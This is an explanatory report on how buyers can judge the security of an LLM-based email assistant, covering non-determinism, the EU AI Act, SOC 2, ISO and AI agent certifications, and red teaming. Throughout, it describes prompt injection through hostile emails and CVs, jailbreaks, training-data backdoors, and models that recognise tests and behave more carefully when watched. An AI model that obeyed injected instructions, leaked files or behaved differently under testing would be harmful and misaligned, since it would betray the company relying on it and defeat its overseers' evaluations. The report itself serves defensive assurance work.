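# Evidence that an AI system is secure: attestation and adversarial testing

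## Attestations, adversarial tests and why AI behaviour varies

Security assurance means gathering evidence that a system will keep to its security requirements while someone attacks it. For systems that run on a large language model (a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue a text piece by piece), this evidence comes mostly from documents in which someone vouches for the system or its maker, and from tests in which someone attacks the system on purpose. An email assistant is a typical system of this kind. It reads a company's incoming mail and can search the company's files and send messages. When a supplier writes to ask about an unpaid invoice, the assistant finds the invoice, drafts an answer and sends it.

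The buyer of such an assistant needs to know whether a stranger could, just by emailing the company, get the assistant to find a confidential file and send it out. The buyer also needs to know whether employees can use the assistant to read files they have no right to open, how often either attack would work, and whether the answers will still hold next month. The danger comes from the assistant's combined ability to take in text from anyone, access secrets and send them out.

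### The terms, applied to the assistant

An attestation is a signed statement by the maker or an outside auditor that certain facts are true or certain practices are followed. The assistant's vendor might attest that it deletes customers' mail after 30 days, and an auditor might attest that the vendor checked every quarter which of its engineers could access customer data. A certificate is a document from an outside body confirming that an organisation or product meets a named standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security.

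A security control is a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit an attack. One example is a rule that lets the assistant search only the folders its current user may open. Another is a filter that scans incoming mail for hostile instructions. A third is a log of every message the assistant sends, which lets the company notice an attack and work out what information leaked, though it doesn't prevent the attack.

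Two kinds of attack matter most for the assistant, and they differ in who carries them out. A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to get it to do what its developer has forbidden. For example, an employee might word a request so that the assistant writes a fraudulent payment demand, which its developer's rules prohibit. In a prompt injection, instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads make the system act for an attacker. The attacker can do this without using the assistant directly, by emailing the company text meant for the assistant and waiting for it to process the mail. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV so that a screening system recommends the applicant for interview.

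Many security writers call this "indirect" prompt injection, as opposed to "direct" prompt injection, in which the user types the overriding instructions. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026), a framework for automated security tests, uses the direct form as its classic example, which brings the term close in meaning to "jailbreak". The distinction is worth keeping for the email assistant because a company can choose its employees but not who writes to it.

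Adversarial testing means attacking a system on purpose to find out whether and how often attacks succeed. It is also called red teaming, a name that comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for the Prussians and red pieces for the enemy. The US National Security Agency began using the practice on classified computer systems in the 1980s, and AI developers borrowed it from there. The paper argues that AI red teaming has become too narrow, because most of it looks for flaws in the model alone and neglects the system around it. Chatting with the assistant's underlying model, for example, can show whether it will produce forbidden text, but not whether a stranger can extract a file. To test that, the tester has to set up the assistant as the company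 would really run it, plant a dummy file, send hostile emails from an outside account, and count how often the file gets out.

### Why the same request gets different answers

The tester has to count because the assistant is a non-deterministic system: it can respond differently to the same input, so that its security failures occur at a rate. Part of this variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the leaders. If token *i* has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

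$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If the scores of two candidate words differ by 1, the model picks the higher-scoring word 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5, and the share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. The model computes each word from the text so far, including the words it has already chosen, so one different word early on can change the rest of the answer. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that at a temperature of 0.7 almost every repeat of a prompt gave a new answer.

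Even if a vendor sets the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the top-scoring token, the model can still give different answers to the same request. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which an open model, Qwen3-235B, received the same one-line request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text was about to give Feynman's birthplace, 992 went on to name Queens and 8 New York City.

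The cause is rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. For example, if it adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1, it returns 0.1. A server that runs a language model processes many customers' requests together, and the size of this batch affects the order of the additions. The number of other people using the service therefore slightly changes the scores for the assistant's next token (a word or part of a word). Usually this makes no difference. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on several kinds of chip and found it negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significant for those between about 0.2 and 0.8, where the choice is close.

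Commercial services can also give different answers to the same question at temperature zero. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 ordinary questions ten times each, at temperature zero, to two Anthropic models. The answers were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Buyers also cannot always choose temperature zero. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature.

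Engineers can remove the rounding effect. When Thinking Machines rewrote the computations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical, but in a speed trial on a smaller model the job took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. Repeatable answers would make the assistant easier to test but not secure, since an attacker can change a word in his email and get a different, equally repeatable answer. NVISO, a security-testing firm, similarly says in its article *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* that temperature zero helps testers reproduce a run, but the model can still break its rules.

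Random variation matters for security because it can change whether a model refuses a harmful request, as well as how it words its answer. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, small by current standards. He gave each model 876 harmful requests, 20 times per request, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the starting numbers for the random draws). A second model graded every response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got more than one grade. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% did, though some of that came from the grader, which did not always give the same text the same grade. In one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, grades varied most where the rule itself was unclear. Of 112 requests to do with copyright, 89% got more than one grade, compared with none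 of 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen used plain requests with no attack technique added, so his results are weak evidence of how often a skilled attacker would succeed.

Behaviour also varies because the same request seldom comes with the same input. When an employee asks the assistant to deal with the morning's mail, the model receives that sentence along with the developer's standing instructions, the emails themselves and whatever the file search returned. On Thursday the inbox and the files differ from Monday's. In the drift study, even slight changes to the prompt at temperature zero raised the share of distinct outputs from 0.24 to 0.57 for GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, and from 0.09 to 0.27 for Llama 3.1 8B. A hostile email that fails in a test inbox with three messages may work in a real one with three hundred, or the other way round.

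Finally, the model itself can change. The vendor of an email assistant often rents its model from another company and reaches it over the internet at a fixed address, or endpoint. The model can change while the endpoint stays the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary software components, which have version numbers and that companies test before adopting. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes at seven providers. Two of the providers they wrote to replied that they could not share details, and two did not answer. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and 34 of the 37 cases involved models whose weights are public. It flagged nothing on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. In a follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection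 in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One matched an entry in a provider's public changelog, which showed that the provider had redirected one model's name to a different model twice the size.

Changes to the software and servers around a model can matter as much as changes to the model itself. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that at first sent 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, and 16% in the worst hour. The company's own evaluations missed the resulting drop in quality. Anthropic wrote that another bug from the same weeks could make the same prompt work on one request and fail on the next. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for six weeks of poor results. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six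 Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the problems to three changes to the product, including a lower default for how much reasoning the model does before it answers. The model's weights did not change. Anthropic said its internal evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems. Both accounts concern the quality of the work, and neither reports a security failure. But a change to an assistant's standing instructions or settings could also alter how it handles a hostile email, and test results from the week before would then apply to a system the company no longer runs.

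### How this differs from an ordinary software flaw

Security testing developed around a different kind of flaw. In SQL injection, a well-known attack on websites, a visitor types a database command into a form field and the database executes it. The same input triggers the flaw every time. A programmer can find the line of code that pastes the visitor's text into the command and replace it with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the text to the database separately so that the database cannot treat the text as a command. Anyone can then repeat the attack to confirm that it fails. Some ordinary flaws, such as those that depend on timing, are also erratic, but they are still in code that a programmer can correct.

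David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection to warn against treating them alike. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the stranger's email as one run of text, with no separate channels for commands and data, and computes a likely next token from it. Its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, so there is no line of code to repair. A developer can train the model to give less weight to instructions inside emails, or mark the emails as untrusted, and both can lower the rate at which attacks succeed. Blocking known attack phrases is less effective because an attacker can reword them endlessly. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, as SQL injection does.

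NVISO describes a team that tested its chatbot against known jailbreaks before release. Within two days, a user had found a variation that the tests did not include. This is an anecdote from a firm that sells security testing, but it is consistent with the results of Lempinen and his co-authors, who ran 25 versions of one jailbreak technique against nine recent models. All nine were vulnerable, to differing degrees. How often such an attack works depends on the model, the attack and the setting, and an attacker who fails can usually try again.

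Much of the email assistant is ordinary software. The login, the access rule on folders and the limit on how many messages it may send per hour are code that behaves the same way each time, so established testing methods work on them. Those methods do not suit the model. The buyer therefore needs to know what a document signed by the vendor or an outside body can show about a system that fails some fraction of the time and can change without notice, and what an attack on that system can show, whether it succeeds or fails.

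## Turning a security requirement into a claim that evidence can support

Security requirements tend to be short. A vendor may promise on its website that "the assistant is protected against prompt injection", and the buyer may copy that sentence into the contract. Suppose a tester then sends the assistant 400 hostile emails, and only the last one gets it to release a dummy file. The buyer will say that the vendor broke its promise, and the vendor will say that stopping 399 of 400 attacks counts as protection. The sentence is too vague to settle the dispute, and the law is often just as vague.

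### What Articles 15 and 55 of the EU AI Act leave open

Article 15 of the Act applies to high-risk AI systems, which include tools for screening job applicants and safety components of some regulated products, but usually not ordinary email assistants. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must design high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The systems must also be "resilient" when "unauthorised third parties" try to exploit a weakness to change what they do or produce. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against attacks such as tampering with training data, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality.

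This wording doesn't settle whether a system is resilient if an applicant's hidden instructions work on one CV in 1,000. The article doesn't specify a tolerated rate, the attacker's skill or patience, or a test. It is also unclear whether the article covers a recruiter who jailbreaks the system, since he has permission to use it and is hardly an unauthorised third party. Providers must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but they need not declare its attack success rate (successful attacks divided by attempts). The Commission is to encourage ways of measuring accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but cybersecurity is not named.

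Some vagueness may be justified here, because the Act covers very different systems and one number would suit few of them. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, notes that the Act makes some broad ethical principles binding on high-risk systems. Article 15 is still worded much like a principle. Providers have time to work out the details. An amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, applies the article from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product. Providers can also meet the article's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, as far as their declaration of conformity under that law covers the same requirements. But whoever carries out a conformity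 assessment, the AI Act's procedure for confirming that a system meets the requirements, will need a more exact version of them than the Act gives.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the European Commission describes as the most advanced models, from a small number of providers. Providers must evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by running and documenting adversarial tests to identify and reduce systemic risks (text reproduced in law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). They must also give the model and its hardware an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection". *Recital 114*, a passage in the Act's preamble published on the European Commission's site, adds that providers should evaluate the model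 before it first goes on the market, and that the testers may be internal or independent.

Article 55 sets no pass mark. A provider meets the duty to test even if its testers break the model many times, though it must then reduce the risks they found. The tests also cover only the model and large-scale harms, such as help with making biological weapons. A buyer learns little from them about whether a stranger could use an email to extract a contract from the company's files.

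Until a European standard exists, providers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, supplies some of what the article lacks. A company that signs it must name the threat actors, including insiders, against whom its security measures should protect the model. It must set measurable tiers for most systemic risks and leave a safety margin in case its tests were too weak or attackers get around its safeguards. Its report to the EU's AI Office must explain how it scored each evaluation, include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each, and state the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for going ahead would no longer hold.

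The code's appendices cover how models are tested and by whom. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) says that test methods must match the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use, and must minimise deception by the model during the test. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes a duty to bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions for models already proven comparably safe and for companies that cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", but each company sets its own threshold for what is sufficient, so two companies could follow the code and tolerate very different rates of attack.

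### The parts of a testable claim

Here is the vendor's sentence about prompt injection rewritten so that a test could support or refute it. The figures are invented.

> An outsider tries to get a company's AI assistant to send information from the Contracts folder to an address outside the company. He has no account at the company, but he knows which assistant it uses and has bought a copy to practise on. He can spend eight hours and send 200 emails. At most 1 in 20 such attacks succeeds, and the tests must support this with 95% confidence. The claim covers release 4.2 of the assistant, with the model version, standing instructions, temperature, mail filter and permissions listed in the test report.

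The asset is the Contracts folder, and the forbidden event is information from it reaching an outside address. The tester should decide beforehand whether a summary of a contract or a single price counts as such information. Other assets and events need their own claims. For example, a hostile email might also make the assistant delete messages or send a customer false bank details, and the claim above could still be true of an assistant that did both. An employee's attempts to read files he isn't allowed to open also need a separate claim, because he starts with an account.

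The attacker's access and knowledge can matter as much as his skill. If he can practise on his own copy of the system, he can discard the emails that fail and send only the ones that worked. A claim that the system resists this attacker is much stronger than a claim that it resists someone who doesn't know the system and can't test his emails first.

The attacker's budget matters because, given enough time, attackers have been able to jailbreak every leading model tested, as Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK AI Security Institute. Jailbreaking took about five hours for help with biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within half a year. The claim "resists jailbreaks" would be false of all these models, but "resists this attacker for one hour" would be true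 of some and false of others. These figures are for jailbreaks, and an emailed prompt injection may take more or less work.

A tolerated rate needs a unit, which in the rewritten claim is a whole attack of up to 200 emails. A vendor might instead report that only 1 hostile email in 1,000 succeeds, which sounds far safer than 1 attack in 20. But if every email had that chance independently of the others, the probability that at least one of 200 would work is

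$$1-(1-0.001)^{200}\approx 0.18$$

or nearly 1 in 5, so the assistant would fail the claim.

The required confidence determines how strong the test has to be. At 95% confidence, if more than 1 in 20 attacks succeeded, the assistant would pass at most 5% of the time. How strict to make both figures depends on the harm a leak would do and the loss from rejecting a sound assistant. The claim includes the version and settings because the assistant can change without notice. If any item listed in the claim changes, the claim needs a new test or a good argument that the change makes no difference.

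### Five kinds of claim and the evidence that suits them

The buyer should work out what kind of claim a requirement makes before asking for evidence. For example, a promise to delete mail after 30 days doesn't involve an attacker, so the buyer doesn't need an attack success rate to check it.

| Claim | Example | Documents | Attack tests | Inspection of the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maker follows a practice | The vendor reviews its engineers' access every quarter | Yes | No | No |
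| A control exists | A filter scans incoming mail | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Attacks succeed at most at a given rate | At most 1 in 20 attacks gets a contract out | No | Yes | No |
| A property is absent | No email can make the assistant leak a file | No | They can only refute it | Sometimes for ordinary code, not yet for the model |
| Harm is limited even if an attack succeeds | A hijacked assistant can write only to approved addresses | No | Partly | Yes |

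Documents are good evidence for claims about practices because practices leave records. An auditor can ask for the last four access reviews, pick some engineers at random, and check that those who left the company lost their access. A tester who sends a thousand hostile emails learns nothing about whether the company removes access when engineers leave.

An inspector can establish that a control such as a message filter exists by checking the settings to see that it is on, and a tester can confirm this by sending a message the filter should block. A signed statement is weaker evidence because it describes the settings at the time of the audit. A filter can also be on and catch hardly anything, so proof that it exists is weak evidence of how often attacks succeed.

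Only testing can establish that rate, because nobody can tell from the model's weights how often a certain kind of email will work. A document can report the result of a test, but the report is only as reliable as the test.

A single successful attack disproves the claim that no email can make the assistant leak a file, but failed attacks can't prove it, however many there are, because the next one might work. In ordinary code, an inspector can sometimes prove that something is absent, for example by showing that the assistant has no function for deleting mail.

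To check a claim that harm is limited, the inspector assumes the attacker controls everything the model writes and works out what the surrounding software would still allow. Tests are also useful because software has bugs. They are easier than usual because the tester can feed the worst possible outputs directly into the surrounding software and see whether the limit holds, without having to find an email that fools the model.

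Article 15 reads like a claim about the rate of failure, or even the absence of failure, because it requires the system itself to be resilient. In use, it can easily become a weaker claim about the provider's practices. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, converts the article into yes-or-no checks, including whether robustness test reports exist. A provider could truthfully answer yes even if its reports showed many failures.

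### The audit gap and fragile assurance

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that this kind of mismatch occurs throughout AI regulation. They say governments increasingly want assurance that a dangerous property is absent, such as a hidden objective (a goal that a model pursues without revealing it), but accept evidence that only shows how the model behaved in a test. They call this behavioural evidence, and it includes red teaming.

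They use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access to a model needed to produce the evidence a law accepts and the access independent checkers can get. They rank access in five levels. At the lowest, the checker can only question the model and read its answers. The next four levels, in ascending order, are access to the developer's documents, access to some of the model's internal computations, access to all of its weights and training data, and inspection by a state with legal powers.

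They coded 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks by colour. Green means that independent checkers can already verify what the instrument specifies, amber that they could do so in part or under special access arrangements, and red that the access needed is not in use at scale. Sixteen were amber, including Article 55, and three were red. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire, was green for some claims and amber for others, and they gave a UN resolution no colour. They did not code Article 15.

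These counts are weak evidence. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the legal texts and relied on secondary sources for the rest. Their text mentions four red entries, but their table has three. They also list the same level of access for Article 55 and SB-53, California's 2025 law on advanced models, yet colour Article 55 amber and SB-53 red. They say SB-53 is red because nobody could verify from outside that a model has no hidden objectives. But the explicit duties they list for SB-53 are to report on catastrophic risks and to disclose incidents promptly, and they infer the claim about hidden objectives from the duty to report on catastrophic risks.

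Their idea of fragile assurance is more useful to a buyer. A safety claim is fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it. A fragile claim may still be true. For example, "The assistant is protected against prompt injection" is fragile if the vendor backs it with an audit of its access reviews, or with an internal test that no outsider can repeat.

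In their table of claim types, behavioural evidence is sufficient to show limits on bias, limits on robustness failures, and that a model has some capability. It is insufficient to show that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive. For those claims they also want evidence from inside the model, though they admit that the methods for getting it are immature. They also concede that behavioural tests are often adequate when the stakes are moderate and the claim is "decomposable", meaning that it breaks down into specific things to measure. The rewritten claim about the Contracts folder meets both conditions, since a tester can count leaks and one leaked contract is not a catastrophe.

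### Does a hidden weakness leave the same record?

The argument behind their table is that a model that hides a property during testing produces the same record as a model that never had it. If so, the record is worthless for telling the two apart. The likelihood ratio expresses this: it divides the probability of a result if the system is insecure by its probability if the system is secure. Here it would be

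$$\frac{P(\text{clean record}\mid\text{hidden property})}{P(\text{clean record}\mid\text{no such property})}=1$$

and a ratio of 1 gives no reason to change one's mind.

This is right if the model recognises every test and never slips, but a model whose answers vary at random might slip. If the property showed itself in 1% of independent trials, 300 trials would all come out clean only about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$), whereas they would always come out clean for a model without the property. Testing can therefore provide some evidence about a model that hides the property imperfectly, but the tester does not know how well the model hides it. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models could distinguish tests from real use. They also cite a blind contest in which teams with tools for looking inside a model did better at finding its hidden objective than a team without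 access to the data, although the data may explain part of that difference.

Security against outside attackers is mostly a different problem, because an assistant that is vulnerable to hostile emails has no reason to conceal it, and a tester can send the same kinds of email an attacker would. If an attack works 1 time in 20 for a criminal, it should work about as often for an equally skilled tester on the same system. A long enough test will therefore produce different results for a vulnerable assistant and a secure one.

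The argument does carry over to attacks that nobody tried. If all the test emails are in English, an assistant that fails only when the hostile email is in Hungarian leaves the same record as one that never fails. No deception is involved, and repeating the English emails would not reveal the failure. The argument also applies almost in full to a backdoor, which an attacker plants by poisoning the training data so that the model misbehaves only when it meets a secret phrase. Article 15 lists data poisoning among the attacks to address, but a tester who does not know the phrase has little chance of finding it. A model might also behave more carefully in a test inbox than in a real one if the test is easy to recognise, and the measured failure rate would then be too low. The tester can make this less likely by filling the inbox with realistic mail and giving the dummy file an ordinary name.

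A limit in the surrounding software avoids much of the problem. If working code lets the assistant write only to addresses that the company has approved, it cannot email a contract to a stranger, whatever hidden behavior the model has. Seth and Sankarapu reply to a similar proposal that such limits address a different question, because laws often concern the model itself. That is true, but the buyer of an email assistant mainly wants to know whether the files will stay in the company.

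## What each attestation and certificate examines

Suppose the vendor of the email assistant answers the buyer's questions with a form signed by the chief executive, a long report from an accounting firm, two certificates for ISO standards and a newer certificate for AI agents. All of them concern security, but together they don't necessarily show that a stranger's email can't get a contract out of the company's files. To find out what each one supports, the buyer has to ask who signed it, what the signer looked at, over what period, and whether anyone attacked the assistant.

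### The maker's own attestation

The US government's form for software suppliers shows what a maker's own attestation can contain. CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024), from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, give the full text. The chief executive signs, or an employee with authority to bind the company. The signer attests that, "to the best of my knowledge", the company "presently makes consistent use" of four groups of practices:

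- It develops software in secure environments, for example by keeping them separate, requiring multi-factor authentication and monitoring for incidents.
- It makes a good-faith effort to keep its own code and the components it takes from others trustworthy.
- It keeps records of where code and components came from, as far as feasible.
- It checks for vulnerabilities with automated tools or similar processes, both continuously and before each release, and lets outsiders report vulnerabilities to it.

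None of this requires a penetration test, in which hired testers attack the product. The vendor must have a policy or process for handling vulnerabilities before release, but it doesn't have to report how many it found or fixed. Automated tools mostly look for flaws in code, and the assistant's weakness to hostile emails is not in its code. The vendor could therefore sign truthfully even if every hostile email worked.

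A company can sign once for all its products, and the attestation stays binding for future versions until the company reports that its practices have changed. That makes sense for a statement about working practices, but the form doesn't show whether a product's model has changed. The form also doesn't cover third-party components built into the product, although the company must attest to certain steps for managing their risks. A model that the vendor rents from another company would probably count as such a component, in which case nobody would have attested to how that company built it.

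The signer has some reason to be honest, because a wilfully false statement may be a crime. But the words "to the best of my knowledge" protect an executive who never asked the company's engineers. A company can avoid the signature by attaching an assessment from an approved outside assessor.

Federal agencies no longer have to collect the form. A September 2022 policy had required them to get an attestation from software producers before using their products, and the common form followed in March 2024. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026 in memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. In it, OMB director Vought (2026) wrote that the old policy "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments" and neglected insecure hardware. Each agency now sets its own requirements according to its risks.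 It may still use the form, and it may require suppliers to provide a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. For a cloud service, the list should describe the environment that serves customers. Inside Government Contracts, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, says it is uncertain whether and how quickly agencies will develop their own processes.

A private buyer can still accept the form, but should check when it was signed, because "presently" refers to that day. A vendor that signed in 2024 may have had no reason to revisit the form since.

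### SOC 2 Type I and Type II

In a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) examination, an independent accountant examines a service company's controls against criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The examination produces a report, not a certificate, as arc42's *SOC 2* points out, though vendors sometimes advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified".

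The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is required. Fitzgerald (2026), in *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, a guide from the compliance-software company Secureframe, counts 61 criteria, 33 of them under security. The vendor designs its own controls, and the auditor judges whether they meet the criteria. A buyer who cares about the Contracts folder should check that the report covers confidentiality, because the vendor decides whether to include that category.

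According to the accounting firm Kahn Litwin, the auditor in a Type I report gives an opinion on the design of the controls on a specific date. In a Type II report, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether the controls worked over a period. That period is commonly 12 months but can range from six to 18, according to Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*.

Suppose a vendor reviews each quarter which engineers can access customer data. For a Type I report, the auditor reads the procedure and judges whether it would catch an account belonging to someone who has left. For a Type II report, the auditor also checks a sample of records from the reviews during the period the report covers. If the vendor skipped the July review, the Type II report should list that as an exception, while a Type I report dated in May could not. An auditor can list exceptions and still give a favourable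 opinion, so the buyer needs to read the tests and results as well as the opinion at the front.

Each Type II report also contains a maker's attestation. A statement published by the US Department of Labor (2022) lists the report's components, which include a description of the system and management's written assertion that the description is fair. The rest of the report covers only what the description includes. If a vendor started with a file-storage service and recently added an AI assistant, its latest report may describe only the storage service.

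SOC 2 auditors question staff, watch procedures and inspect records and settings, but they don't carry out attacks, such as sending hostile emails. If the vendor lists an annual penetration test among its controls, the auditor checks that the test took place and that the vendor dealt with the findings. The testers may have attacked the login page without testing the model.

### The AI gap in SOC 2

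The current SOC 2 criteria date from 2017, and the AICPA last revised the guidance on them in 2022. None of the criteria is specific to AI, but an auditor can examine AI risks under the general ones. The accounting firm Baker Tilly advises companies to include these risks in the existing framework, for example in the risk assessment. Vendors and auditors have to decide for themselves how to do this.

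Two favourable reports can therefore rest on very different tests for the same criterion. One vendor might list as a control a quarterly test in which outsiders attack its assistant with hostile emails, and its auditor would read the testers' reports. Another might list a training course on the responsible use of AI, and its auditor would check who attended. The buyer can see the difference only by comparing the controls and tests that the two reports list.

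In its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tells auditors who receive a SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001 report to check whether its scope included AI-specific risks. The Alliance promotes its own AI assurance scheme and gains if the older ones look inadequate, but the AICPA is now proposing to add AI to its own criteria.

In October 2026 the AICPA published a draft update to its SOC 2 criteria with new "points of focus" on AI, including prompt manipulation, data poisoning and the monitoring of models (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). It is taking comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to examinations that start on or after 31 December 2027, though companies may adopt them earlier. The AICPA also wants to update the criteria for the system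 description (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

The draft would only partly close the gap. It cuts the number of criteria from 61 to 50, and Fitzgerald cites a count of 17 that contain AI language. It mentions prompt injection under access controls and third-party AI models under vendor management. But all of this is in the points of focus, which are guidance that an auditor may consider but need not cover point by point. According to the draft, guidance on applying the criteria to AI components is still being prepared. An auditor would have firmer grounds for asking about hostile emails, but two auditors could still ask different questions and accept different answers.

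### ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers an organisation's information security management system, which is how it identifies risks, chooses controls, checks that they work and corrects what doesn't. A certification body first reviews the organisation's documents and then checks whether its staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit every year in between.

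The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 lists 93 controls in an annex. The organisation writes a "statement of applicability", which records which controls it uses and why it leaves out the rest. The certificate is usually a page or two long and names a scope, such as a data centre or a single product team, so a buyer should ask for the statement of applicability too. Even with both documents, the buyer will see less than in a SOC 2 Type II report, which describes the auditor's tests and their results.

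The auditors check that the vendor has a working process, but such a process can still produce an insecure product. Suppose the vendor's risk assessment finds that a hostile email could make the assistant leak a file. The standard lets the manager responsible for that risk accept it, as long as the vendor follows its own rules for accepting risks and keeps a record. The vendor would still conform to the standard even though the assistant remained vulnerable.

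ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. It requires an organisation to have policies, assign responsibilities, and assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, notes that the standard covers this management system, not the behaviour of an AI agent. The certificate belongs to the company, so a vendor that advertises an "ISO 42001-certified assistant" has misdescribed it. The same certificate can cover two of the company's assistants even if hostile emails succeed against one a hundred times as often as against the other.

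Someone auditing a vendor against ISO/IEC 42001 may well ask whether the vendor considered prompt injection and carried out the measures it planned, but doesn't have to attempt a prompt injection.

### The AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a list of controls for AI services. Its STAR for AI programme has a public registry for companies assessed against the matrix. At Level 1, a company publishes its own answers to a questionnaire based on the matrix. Level 2 adds an assessment by an outside body.

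The June 2026 guidelines for application providers, the companies that build products on top of models, give auditors detailed instructions. Under AIS-09, the control on inputs, the auditor verifies that the company has processes and technical measures against hostile inputs, including those in other languages and in media other than text. The auditor also confirms that AI-specific red teaming takes place "periodically" and that the company uses the findings to improve its defences. AIS-10, the control on outputs, calls for similar checks on unsafe outputs and on "excessive agency", which covers harmful actions that an AI system takes on its own. For secure development, the auditor may ask for logs of adversarial tests. AIS-11 covers the security boundaries of agents, such as which actions each agent may take.

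For the buyer of an email assistant, this is far more relevant than a general review of management, because the auditor has to look at defences against the attack the buyer fears. But in most of these steps the auditor examines evidence of attacks that someone else carried out. The instruction to "verify" input filters might mean running attacks against them or reading the vendor's test results, and the buyer should ask which the auditor did. The guidelines on inputs and outputs set no interval for red teaming, no budget for the attacker and no maximum attack success rate. A vendor whose testers extracted a file in one attack out of five could arguably satisfy the guidelines by documenting the finding and improving the filter, even if one attack in ten still got through.

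### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as sending email as well as writing text. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. AIUC routinely tests agents with attacks as part of certification and issues the certificate, while an accredited audit firm collects the other evidence. Schellman (2026), the first such firm, describes thousands of adversarial scenarios derived from real incidents and quarterly tests of the agent's behaviour. Sensiba (2026), another audit firm, says that auditors review the code, configuration and logs of the system in use, and that AIUC sends thousands of adversarial prompts before it issues a certificate.

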